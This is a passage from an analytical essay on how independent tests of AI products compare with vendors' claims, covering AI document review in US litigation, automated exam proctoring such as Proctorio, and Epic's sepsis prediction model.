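3. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering with search terms first, to make it run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and to make it disclose elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers.
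4. In an order filed on 1 July, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests.

On the first two, Beeler found that filtering with search terms was a reasonable practice and that the plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow. Two employees' files alone came to more than 800 gigabytes, according to DLA Piper (2026), and processing everything would have been expensive. She ordered the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days.

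On the metrics, she relied on the parties' agreed discovery protocol, which set the case's rules for finding and handing over electronic files. It required the parties to disclose their use of TAR, and she treated aiR as a form of TAR. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) points out that the parties negotiated the protocol in 2023, without AI review in mind, and did not try to amend it.

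Peck and a colleague at DLA Piper, where he now works, describe *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept the use of generative AI to make the final decision on responsiveness. That is true only in a limited sense, because the plaintiffs never challenged that use. Traylor wrote in *When the Court Doesn't Blink*, Relativity's commentary on the case, that approval of AI review was "never really up for discussion". She meant this as good news for users of the product, but it also means that no judge had to decide whether aiR was accurate enough, so the order is weak evidence that it was. The order also does not bind other courts.

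### Who has to show that something is wrong

The producing party has a good claim to choose its own method. It knows its files, usually pays for the search, and has a lawyer who must certify the result. The rules also require only a reasonable search, as Peck noted in *Da Silva Moore*. If every opponent could inspect the process, the parties would argue at length about searches. Courts therefore disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side looked for documents. Beeler applied *Taylor v. Google* (2024), which held that a party must show a specific deficiency in what it has received before getting such information. She found that the size of LinkedIn's document population was not enough.

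In *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter welcomed the result in *Schulte*, arguing that generative AI is simply another predictive engine in an established process of scoping, classifying and validating. That is a fair reason not to invent new rules for it. But that process includes validation, and the decision left the plaintiffs unable to examine the validation results.

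The requesting party has difficulty showing that a production is deficient because the evidence is usually in the documents it did not get. ComplexDiscovery notes that only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion. The requesting party can look for gaps, such as an email that mentions an attachment that wasn't produced or an employee whose messages stop for three months. Forrest expects AI to make such searches much cheaper. These searches could expose a badly incomplete production, but they can't measure recall, and a review that missed 40% of the relevant documents more or less at random might leave few obvious gaps.

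The day after *Schulte* was filed, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the same district court took a different approach in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the FTC thought Uber was producing suspiciously few documents, since only about 10% of those reviewed were responsive. Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad, but the FTC suspected that reviewers were defining responsiveness too narrowly. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data" and ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen, non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked as not responsive when they first trained the software.

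Uber had argued that its choices of training documents were its lawyers' protected work. Hixson replied that if coding decisions were protected, responsive documents would be too, and nobody would ever have to produce anything. But he refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was only 11 days away.

The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the FTC could point to a low response rate and a small production, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs had only a document count and a protocol that entitled them to little. But a 10% response rate proves nothing by itself, and Hixson ordered the sample because he could not tell which explanation was right. His approach requires reading 300 documents and gives the requesting party a realistic way to find a problem.

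Judge John Bates in Washington, DC, went further a week later. In a case about the administration of class-action settlements, he allowed TAR only under a protocol agreed in advance, according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026). He wrote that discovery would be "a black box" without some validation.

### Negotiation as a remedy

Courts may refuse to order disclosure later, so the requesting party's best chance is to bargain for it at the start. The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* did so, and a magistrate judge entered their agreed protocol on 7 July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* describes its terms. A party using AI to decide which documents are responsive must disclose the model, its version and every prompt, and must report any later change to a prompt within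 three business days. It must also sample the documents that the AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which usually means reading about 2,400 of them. The parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be responsive.

These terms give the other side much more than the *Schulte* plaintiffs received. The elusion sample also suits this kind of review better than the older kind, because if the AI decides on every document, all its wrong rejections are in the excluded group, where the sample can detect them.

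The 3% ceiling is a weak guarantee, though, because it limits the elusion rate and not recall. Suppose an AI tool reviews a million documents, excludes 900,000 and just meets the ceiling. It has missed 27,000 responsive documents. How serious that is depends on how many there were to begin with:

| Responsive documents in the million | Missed | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 27,000 | 23,000 | 46% |
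| 100,000 | 27,000 | 73,000 | 73% |

If only 20,000 of the million documents were responsive, a tool that excluded everything would have an elusion rate of 2% and would pass without finding any of them. A party that negotiates for an elusion ceiling should therefore also ask for a recall estimate, which the same sample could help provide.

Bargaining works best when somebody can force a decision. In a health-care case involving Zelis, the parties filed competing TAR protocols in June 2026 and disagreed about the validation method, among other things (*Joint Status Report*, 2026). The judge scheduled a hearing for 23 July, but the parties had agreed by the time of Boal's *Scheduling Order* (2026), just before that date. The hearing date may not have caused the agreement, but it gave both sides a reason to reach one.

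Government agencies have even more leverage. Moreland reported in 2019 that the antitrust authorities at the Department of Justice and the FTC required companies to get approval for a TAR method in advance and to supply their validation statistics. A private plaintiff cannot impose these requirements. When two companies sue each other, both have files to search, and each may accept strict rules so that its opponent will too. Someone suing a large company usually has few documents, and so has little to offer in exchange.

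The requesting party also needs someone who knows what to ask for, and the available experts have interests of their own. Grossman and Cormack own the trademarks "Continuous Active Learning" and "CAL", and in their 2020 chapter they call that method the industry standard. Forrest works for ILS, a firm that advises plaintiffs, and has criticised elusion tests in court since 2013. An adversarial process can still work fairly well when both sides hire experts. In the Uber passenger case, Grossman worked for Uber and Forrest for the plaintiffs. The court accepted Grossman's argument that Uber's software needed no separately negotiated training set, and cited Forrest in support of letting the plaintiffs check the sample. When only one side can afford an expert, the other has nobody to spot a figure like the 3% ceiling.

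There is little evidence yet on whether negotiated tests lead to more complete productions. Judges issued these orders before the reviews were finished, so the orders show what the parties had to measure but not the results. A good result in one case is also weak evidence of how the software will perform in the next, because the documents, reviewers and prompts will differ. The parties may also keep their figures confidential, leaving the next buyer with only the vendor's figures.

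## Online exam proctoring: what vendors measured and what they did not

Universities that bought proctoring software usually had no estimate of how much cheating it caught, whereas in document review, lawyers argue about how to estimate recall. Swissnex in Boston's *Online Proctoring Services*, a report for a Swiss university, calls the scientific evidence that such services work "slim". Demand for the software jumped when the pandemic closed exam halls. The report says that one vendor, Proctorio, monitored 4 million exams in 2019 and 21 million in 2020.

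A university would want to know the software's sensitivity and precision, but it can't measure them from an ordinary exam because nobody knows for certain who cheated. A tester can get around this by asking some students to cheat. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands did this with Proctorio. Apart from two earlier experiments at their own university, they found no research on whether proctoring software catches cheaters.

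### What the software does

In a letter to six US senators, Proctorio (2021) described its automated product, which works roughly like this:

1. The instructor chooses what to record: webcam, microphone, screen, web pages visited, or a scan of the room.
2. Before the exam, the software checks that the webcam can see a face. After three failed attempts a chat opens with a support agent, who can let the student in.
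3. During the exam, the software marks moments when it finds no face or two faces, when the student's head movements suggest looking away, and when it picks up suspicious sounds.
4. Afterwards, the instructor gets the recordings and a list of students ranked by suspicion, using weights that the instructor can change.
5. The instructor decides whether anyone cheated.

Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face without identifying the person. Gaze detection estimates which way a person is looking, but not what they are looking at, so it cannot distinguish a student who keeps looking down to read hidden notes from one who is working out an answer on paper.

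### The evidence vendors offered

ProctorU, a competitor, reported a cheating rate of 1% for January to March 2020 and 8% for April to June, according to Swissnex. More students may have cheated, ProctorU may have caught a larger share of them, or its staff may have reported cases on weaker evidence. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they omit cheating that went undetected.

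Comparisons of exam scores are better evidence, though mainly of deterrence. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) found that average scores in two online courses fell by 10% to 20% after the courses introduced Respondus Monitor, another automated product. A fall that large suggests that many students had been cheating and stopped. Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* cites a study by Jenelle Conaway, an accounting professor, who found that students stopped using the answer site Chegg once they could not open new tabs and knew that somebody might review their activity. Neither result shows how often the software catches a student it has failed to deter. Blocking new tabs, which requires no AI, also explains part of Conaway's result.

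Vendors also cite surveys. Proctorio's *Proctoring Decisions Can’t Be Made in a Vacuum* reports that 64% of 245 online students chose AI proctoring as their first preference. The post also discusses research on anxiety, but gives no detection rate. It cites *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021), which surveyed 237 students who had used Proctorio. The post quotes the paper's finding that worry about wrongful flags did not directly harm exam performance. The paper also found that students were anxious and afraid of wrongful flags, but the post describes this only as "concern" among some students.

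The industry also helps write its own guidance, as vendors did with EDRM's guidelines for document review. The Association of Test Publishers, a trade body for companies that sell tests and testing services, wrote *Proctoring Best Practices* (2015) with the National College Testing Association, which represents people who run college test centres.

### "The software only flags"

Proctorio told the senators that its software could not make inaccurate determinations because it "does not make any determinations about breaches of exam integrity". The instructor makes them after looking at the recordings. This is sensible, since no student should fail a course because a camera lost sight of their face.

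Accuracy still matters when the software only ranks suspected cheaters for an instructor to review. A mammogram does not diagnose cancer either, but doctors still need to know how many cancers it misses and how many healthy women have further tests because of it. Wherever the instructor stops reading, the list has a sensitivity (the share of cheaters included so far) and a precision (the share of students included so far who cheated). If the vendor measures neither, it has no basis for claiming that the product is good at detecting cheating. EFF, a US digital-rights group that opposes much of this software, complained in 2021 that vendors advertised automatic detection to customers but played down the automation when critics asked about mistakes.

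The position also fits the login check poorly, because there the software does decide whether a student can start the exam, at least until a support agent steps in. Proctorio said the average wait for an agent in 2020 was about 12 seconds.

The larger problem is that many instructors never looked at the recordings. When ProctorU stopped selling AI-only proctoring in May 2021, it said that only about 10% of faculty reviewed the video of flagged students. A University of Iowa audit found a similar figure of 14%, which EFF describes as a share of faculty and Swissnex as a share of reports. ProctorU had a commercial reason to publicise its figure, because it was moving customers to a service in which its own staff check the flags. Swissnex puts AI-only proctoring at $5 or less per exam and the version with a human check at $5 to $8. But the figure also reflected badly on a product ProctorU had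 been selling.

The figures do not establish EFF's conclusion that instructors were punishing students without watching the videos, perhaps most of the time. An instructor who ignored the video may also have ignored the flag, in which case the student was not harmed and the software did not catch anyone.

Paying for human review seems to help. The University of Nebraska's business school had ProctorU employees check students at the start of the exam and audit the recordings afterwards. Swissnex reports that most of the suspicious cases the auditors referred were worth investigating. This is one customer's account, and it doesn't show how many cheaters the auditors missed.

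### The Twente experiment

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 30 paid volunteers, all computer science students, took a specially written version of a first-year exam. Six were told to cheat, five to act nervously but answer honestly, and 19 to take the exam as usual. Proctorio flagged none of the 30. Staff who did not know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings. They caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student.

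The cheaters chose their own methods. Several ran the exam on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, which let them search the web freely. Others talked to friends over audio calls, and one used paper notes and a phone. Proctorio recorded an odd screen size for the virtual machines, but also for many honest students.

Six cheaters are very few. The exact 95% confidence interval for zero detections in six attempts runs from 0% to about 46%. The upper limit is the detection rate *p* at which six misses in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

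(1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.46

If Proctorio caught 30% of such cheaters, it would still miss all six about 12% of the time, so the data do not support the researchers' conclusion that sensitivity is "very close to zero". The interval also assumes that the six results were independent, but the cheaters knew who the others were, could discuss their plans and mostly chose similar methods, so the true uncertainty is greater. The result for honest students is also uncertain, since zero false alarms among 24 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

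The choice of threshold helps explain why Proctorio produced no false alarms and no detections. The software scores suspicion from 0 to 100 and by default treats 60 or more as high. On the default settings, nobody scored above 51.

Bergmans and colleagues tried a rule recommended by Eindhoven University of Technology, under which staff review the top 20% of scores. One of the six cheaters was in that group, apparently the one the reviewers caught. A random fifth of the students would also have included about one cheater on average (6 × 20% = 1.2). The researchers then adjusted the settings using their knowledge of who had cheated, which should have favored the software. Two more cheaters reached the top 20%, but the human reviewers had cleared both. The other three stayed out of the top 20% even when the researchers tried to design settings to catch each one individually.

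The software's scores guided the human check, so it was not a separate test of what people can see. Reviewers watched a whole recording only if it scored above 30. They spot-checked those that scored 20 or below, including one cheater's recording, which scored 13.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Computer science students are better than most at getting around software, and the cheaters may have been unusually calm because no grade was at stake. The volunteers may also have had strong views about proctoring, which was unpopular among the university's students. None of the volunteers tried anything obvious, such as sitting next to a friend, which the researchers think the software would catch. However, the researchers had asked for technical methods because an earlier informal test suggested that cheat sheets were almost undetectable, so a wider range of methods might not have helped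 Proctorio.

In response, Proctorio's spokesperson, David Lux, referred Motherboard, Vice's technology site, to three studies with larger samples and students from more disciplines. Motherboard found that the studies used surveys or statistical models to estimate cheating rates and attitudes, and that none was designed to test whether the software catches cheaters. Lux's complaint about sample size was fair, but Proctorio was well placed to run a larger experiment itself. If it had paid 100 students to cheat and missed them all, the upper limit on the detection rate would have dropped from 46% to under 4%. Catching 50 of them would have let it report a detection rate of roughly 40% to 60%.

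A vendor might reasonably withhold its results for each method of cheating, because students would learn which ones work. It could still publish an overall detection rate and show universities the details in confidence.

The experiment also took place before students had chatbots that could answer most exam questions. In May 2025 Proctorio published a post titled "How Proctorio Blocks Cluely", about an AI assistant that can display answers on the user's screen. Blocking one program is useful, but it does not show how many students who use AI get caught. A student can also photograph a question with a phone, and the Twente reviewers could not see what students did below chest height.

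### Faces the software did not find

Face detection is easier to test than cheating detection, because anyone can see whether a picture contains a face. Proctorio told the senators that it knew of fewer than five complaints linking a face or gaze detection problem to race, and that it believed lighting or webcams had caused the problem in every case. It added that millions of people in mostly non-white countries had used the product. Complaints are a poor measure of errors, though, because a student who gets into the exam on the second attempt may not complain.

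Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher, doubted the figure and examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension. According to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, she found face-detection files with the same names as those in OpenCV, a free software library, and showed that the two sets of models gave identical results on the same faces. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted reproduced her analysis. Satheesan then ran the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a public collection of labelled photographs. The models missed 57% of Black faces, 41% of Middle Eastern faces, 40% of white faces and 33% of Latino faces.

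Proctorio objects that FairFace includes children, cartoons and people hiding their faces, and contains no webcam pictures. This is a good objection to the absolute figures, because software that missed 40% of white students in a real exam would be unusable. It is weaker against the gap between groups, unless the difficult pictures were more common among the Black faces.

Proctorio also says Satheesan tested the wrong models. In a separate post, it concedes that OpenCV's default models "might have bias" but says it trains its own on webcam images from a balanced mix of people. It says outsiders had tested either outdated models or decoy files, which it has since removed from the extension. When Motherboard asked in 2021 whether the company had adapted OpenCV's models, its spokesperson did not answer. Outsiders need to know which files a product uses to check it properly, and decoys make those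 files harder to identify. Proctorio could settle the matter by publishing its own models' error rates for each group.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem with the photographs by studying real exams, although it covers a different product, Respondus Monitor. It examined the software's reports on about 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020.

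| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the exam in which the software found a face | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| All flags | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Flags for a missing face | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The software also gave darker-skinned students higher priority for review. The researchers watched the 298 videos still available and found no significant differences between the groups in cheating, noise or movement out of the frame. Darker-skinned and medium-skinned students were slightly more often lit from behind or from the side. Lighting may explain part of the gap, but the report shows instructors only the flags.

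The group of darker-skinned students was small, and classifying skin tone was difficult. Two raters using a six-point scale agreed exactly on only 47% of a sample, so the researchers merged the six categories into three. They did not find out whether the flags led instructors to accuse anyone. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) lends their result some support. It tested software used for US law school and bar exams and found that the software flagged people with certain skin tones more readily.

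The Louisville videos also give a rough check on detection. The researchers saw possible cheating in 12 of them, and Respondus Monitor had rated eight of those as low priority. Of the 65 students it had rated medium or high, only four were among the 12. These figures depend on what the researchers could see, and at Twente, people watching the recordings missed five of six known cheaters.

### An audit by the adviser

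Proctorio's main answer to questions about bias is an audit by BABL AI, a consultancy it hired in September 2020. According to the letter to the senators, BABL AI would advise on developing new algorithms to detect faces and gaze direction, audit the finished version, assess its likely impact and help write a policy on acceptable use. The consultancy would therefore audit algorithms it had helped to shape, for the company that sold them. BABL AI's *WSJ: BABL AI Helps Proctoring Firm with Bias* calls the arrangement a "partnership". This is hard to describe as a third-party assessment under the international definitions in Carnahan and Phelps's primer.

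Proctorio had a similar arrangement for accessibility. My Blind Spot, a non-profit consultancy, audited the product, advised on its design and described Proctorio as "leaps and bounds" ahead of its competitors. Combining the two roles helps because an adviser who understands the system can get faults fixed before release. The audit is evidence that Proctorio worked on accessibility, but a buyer would still need a separate test of how accessible the product is.

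Proctorio reports that its auditors found "no measurable bias"; its *Response to RTL Nieuws* says "no significant bias". Either phrase is more reassuring if the auditors tested many people. Suppose the software fails for 2% of lighter-skinned people and 6% of darker-skinned people. A test with 100 people in each group would miss that difference about 70% of the time, and the auditor could truthfully report no significant bias. Proctorio says it makes the reports available to current and prospective customers, which helps universities more than the students who have to use the software.

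The audit's described scope leaves out the main question about the product, which is whether a missing face or a glance to the side is good evidence of cheating. Testing face and gaze detection can show whether the software finds everyone's face equally well, but it cannot answer that question.

### Robin Pocornie's case

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, had trouble getting into her online exams. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the proctoring software, Proctorio, gave messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". When she complained, the university asked Proctorio, which said that an external investigation had found nothing wrong. The university suggested that her internet connection was a more likely cause. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan* (2022),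 a Dutch minister's answers to parliament, describes the evidence behind the university's denial as a confidential study by the software's maker. Pocornie was not allowed to read the study, which made it hard for her to challenge.

She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022 it found that she had presented enough facts to presume discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to prove otherwise, according to its *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Unlike the judge in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the institute shifted the burden of proof to the party with access to the data.

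In October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had met that burden and that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. According to Proctorio's account of the university's investigation, login records showed that she had entered 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and the other after a two-minute delay. Proctorio says that in a chat during that delay, she and its agent attributed the problem to her glasses. These records are relevant to whether she was at a disadvantage, but they provide little evidence about how the software treats darker-skinned students in general. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) describes the finding as one about this individual case.

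The institute did find that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint, which the university left for seven months. But Erasmus Magazine reports that the institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because it understood why the university had relied on Proctorio's own information under the pressure of the pandemic. A university buying the software today would find it harder to justify that reliance, because the emergency is over and EU law treats exam monitoring as a high-risk use of AI.

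### The California bar exams

The largest public set of reviewed flags comes from California's bar exam, which was held remotely in October 2020 using software from ExamSoft. EFF reports that the process flagged more than 3,000 people, over a third of test takers. After further review, the State Bar of California cleared 98% of them and implicated 47. If all 47 cheated and nobody who was cleared did, the flags were correct less than 2% of the time. ExamSoft had told the US Senate that human reviewers checked recordings before it sent its reports, so human review does not guarantee accurate flags.

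The published results do not show the process's sensitivity, the share of cheaters it caught, because they cover only flagged candidates. Roughly 6,000 others had no flag. If 1% of those 6,000 cheated, the process missed 60 people and caught 47 of 107 cheaters, or 44%. If 3% cheated, it caught 47 of 227, or 21%. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged recordings, as lawyers do with unread documents in an elusion test, would have narrowed the range, but would still have missed cheating the camera could not see. EFF cites a state auditor's finding that the State Bar gave ExamSoft a new five-year, $4 million contract without evaluating whether it was the best value.

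In April 2025 the State Bar disclosed that ACS Ventures, its psychometrician (a specialist in whether exams measure what they should), had used AI to help draft 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions on the February exam. ACS Ventures was also responsible for validating the questions, so it was checking some of its own work.

The State Bar replied that content panels and a subject-matter expert had reviewed the questions before the exam. That review was a safeguard, provided the reviewers were free to reject questions. The State Bar also said that the scored multiple-choice questions as a whole had exceeded its reliability target of 0.80. Reliability measures how consistently an exam ranks candidates, not whether each answer is legally correct. Only 23 of the 171 questions (13%) were AI-assisted, so the others could have kept the overall figure high even if those 23 were poor. A separate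 analysis of the 23 questions by a psychometrician who had not helped draft them would have been a better check.

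## A hospital sepsis alarm: Epic's figures and the outside tests

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can check a medical alarm against thousands of known outcomes. They have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that the vendor Epic Systems builds into its electronic health records. Their results range from very good to no better than chance, sometimes for the same patients.

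Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't tell which patients with an infection will become dangerously ill. An alarm is most useful if it goes off before doctors suspect sepsis.

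Researchers had developed many warning models, but few hospitals adopted them. According to Healthcare Innovation, health record vendors instead put alarms into software that clinicians already used. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record software, and 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the sepsis model.

The first version combines vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and other data into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

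### The Michigan test

Epic told customers that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, so the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital chooses. It also doesn't measure how often an alarm will be right.

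In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own medical centre, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at a threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who triggered no alarm, was 83%. The model raised an alarm for 18% of all hospitalisations.

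Only 12% of those alarms were correct. This positive predictive value follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence of sepsis, which was 2,552 ÷ 38,455, or 6.6%:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)]

= 0.022 ÷ 0.181 = 12%

The model caught 843 sepsis cases and raised 6,128 false alarms, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to one. Even if the model had caught every case, only 29% of its alarms would have been correct at the same false-alarm rate.

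The most valuable alarms are for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of developing sepsis. The researchers reported this as 7% of all sepsis cases, but a better comparison is with the cases that doctors treated late. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, so roughly 680 did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 870 late-treated cases, or 21%. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each of those 183.

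### Where the gap came from

Epic and the Michigan researchers used different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted any patient whose record included a billing code for it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. His team used clinical criteria based on those of two federal agencies, although one way to meet their definition still required a diagnosis code alongside the clinical signs. The choice of definition seems to affect the results a good deal. Dutta and colleagues mention another outside study of the same model, which used billing codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. That study covered different patients, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in results.

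The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic dated it from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and Singh pointed out that clinicians sometimes miss it.

A third difference was which scores the testers counted. Antibiotic orders are among the model's inputs, so its score can rise because a doctor has already begun treatment. If the tester includes scores from after that point, the model gets credit for the doctor's diagnosis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, using a threshold of 6.

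| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model, hospital and definition of sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the last row comes closest to measuring what a hospital wants from an early warning.

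That row may understate the performance of Epic's model, however. The researchers used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, so they had more chances of a high score than patients whose doctors acted within hours. Less information is also available early in a stay. The researchers built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison suggests that Epic's model relied partly on doctors' suspicions, but that much of the drop would have happened anyway.

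Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic had tested whether its score could separate patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis from everyone else. A hospital buying an alarm wants to know whether it will identify patients whom staff would otherwise treat late. Epic could report its results honestly and still mislead the hospital about what the alarm would do.

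### Epic's reply

Epic said the Michigan researchers had not done the tuning that should come before real use. It said their threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who "otherwise might have been missed" (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

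The 183 patients are a potential benefit, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms. But it would also have lowered sensitivity below 33% and probably reduced the number of late-treated patients the model caught. The hospital's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The reply also does not explain the AUC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

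Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that customers could see the full formula, the inputs and its accuracy figures. That access would help a hospital with the staff to run its own test, but it did not extend to outsiders.

Two years later, Epic objected to a study that used a higher threshold. In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (2023), Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues examined 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals, using a threshold of 8. They set "time zero" at 15 minutes before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Of 1,324 patients with sepsis unrelated to Covid-19, only 261 (20%) had reached the threshold by then. Among all those who ever reached it, the median time was 68 minutes after time zero.

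An older checklist called SIRS, which uses signs such as temperature and heart rate, flagged 43% of the 1,324 by time zero. But it raised false alarms for 58% of patients without sepsis, compared with 27% for Epic's model. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that its model was the most accurate of the tools in the study and that most customers used a threshold several points lower, which would give earlier alarms. At the threshold of 8, Epic's model did have the highest average of sensitivity and specificity, at 79%, but that figure counted scores from the whole stay, including those after doctors had acted.

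Epic had now called a threshold of 6 low and a threshold of 8 high, although it recommended anything from 5 to 8. Both objections reasonably describe the trade-off, since a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Quoting the sensitivity from one threshold with the false-alarm rate from another would hide this trade-off.

### Different hospitals, different results

A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, from January 2020 to June 2022, tested whether Michigan was unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the individual hospitals. Even the highest was below Epic's range.

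The model did worst at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and best at two where 4% to 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

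Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two Michigan studies and got an average AUC of 0.65. The Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, so the average counts some patients twice. The results also vary so much that the average is a poor prediction of the AUC at any one hospital.

Hospitals still installed the first version after these problems were published. Harris Health, a public system in Houston, did so in December 2022, about 18 months after the first Michigan study. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it on 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments. Sensitivity was 15% and positive predictive value 8% when they counted an alarm as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, and 41% and 31% when they counted sepsis at any time in the stay. Half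 of the correct alarms in this second count came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022, trained on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a clinical definition that requires suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients' records. Epic reports AUCs between 0.83 and 0.88 for the second version, and this time outside tests have produced similar figures.

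The largest study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system.

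False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct. The score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a threshold chosen at one hospital could work badly at another.

The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. The excluded patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. Excluding them is defensible, since an alarm has little chance to give early warning to someone who arrives with sepsis, but an emergency department needs to know how many such patients it sees.

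Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the alarm on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its scores, so the alarm could not influence the treatment that helped define who had sepsis. They evaluated it against three definitions of sepsis.

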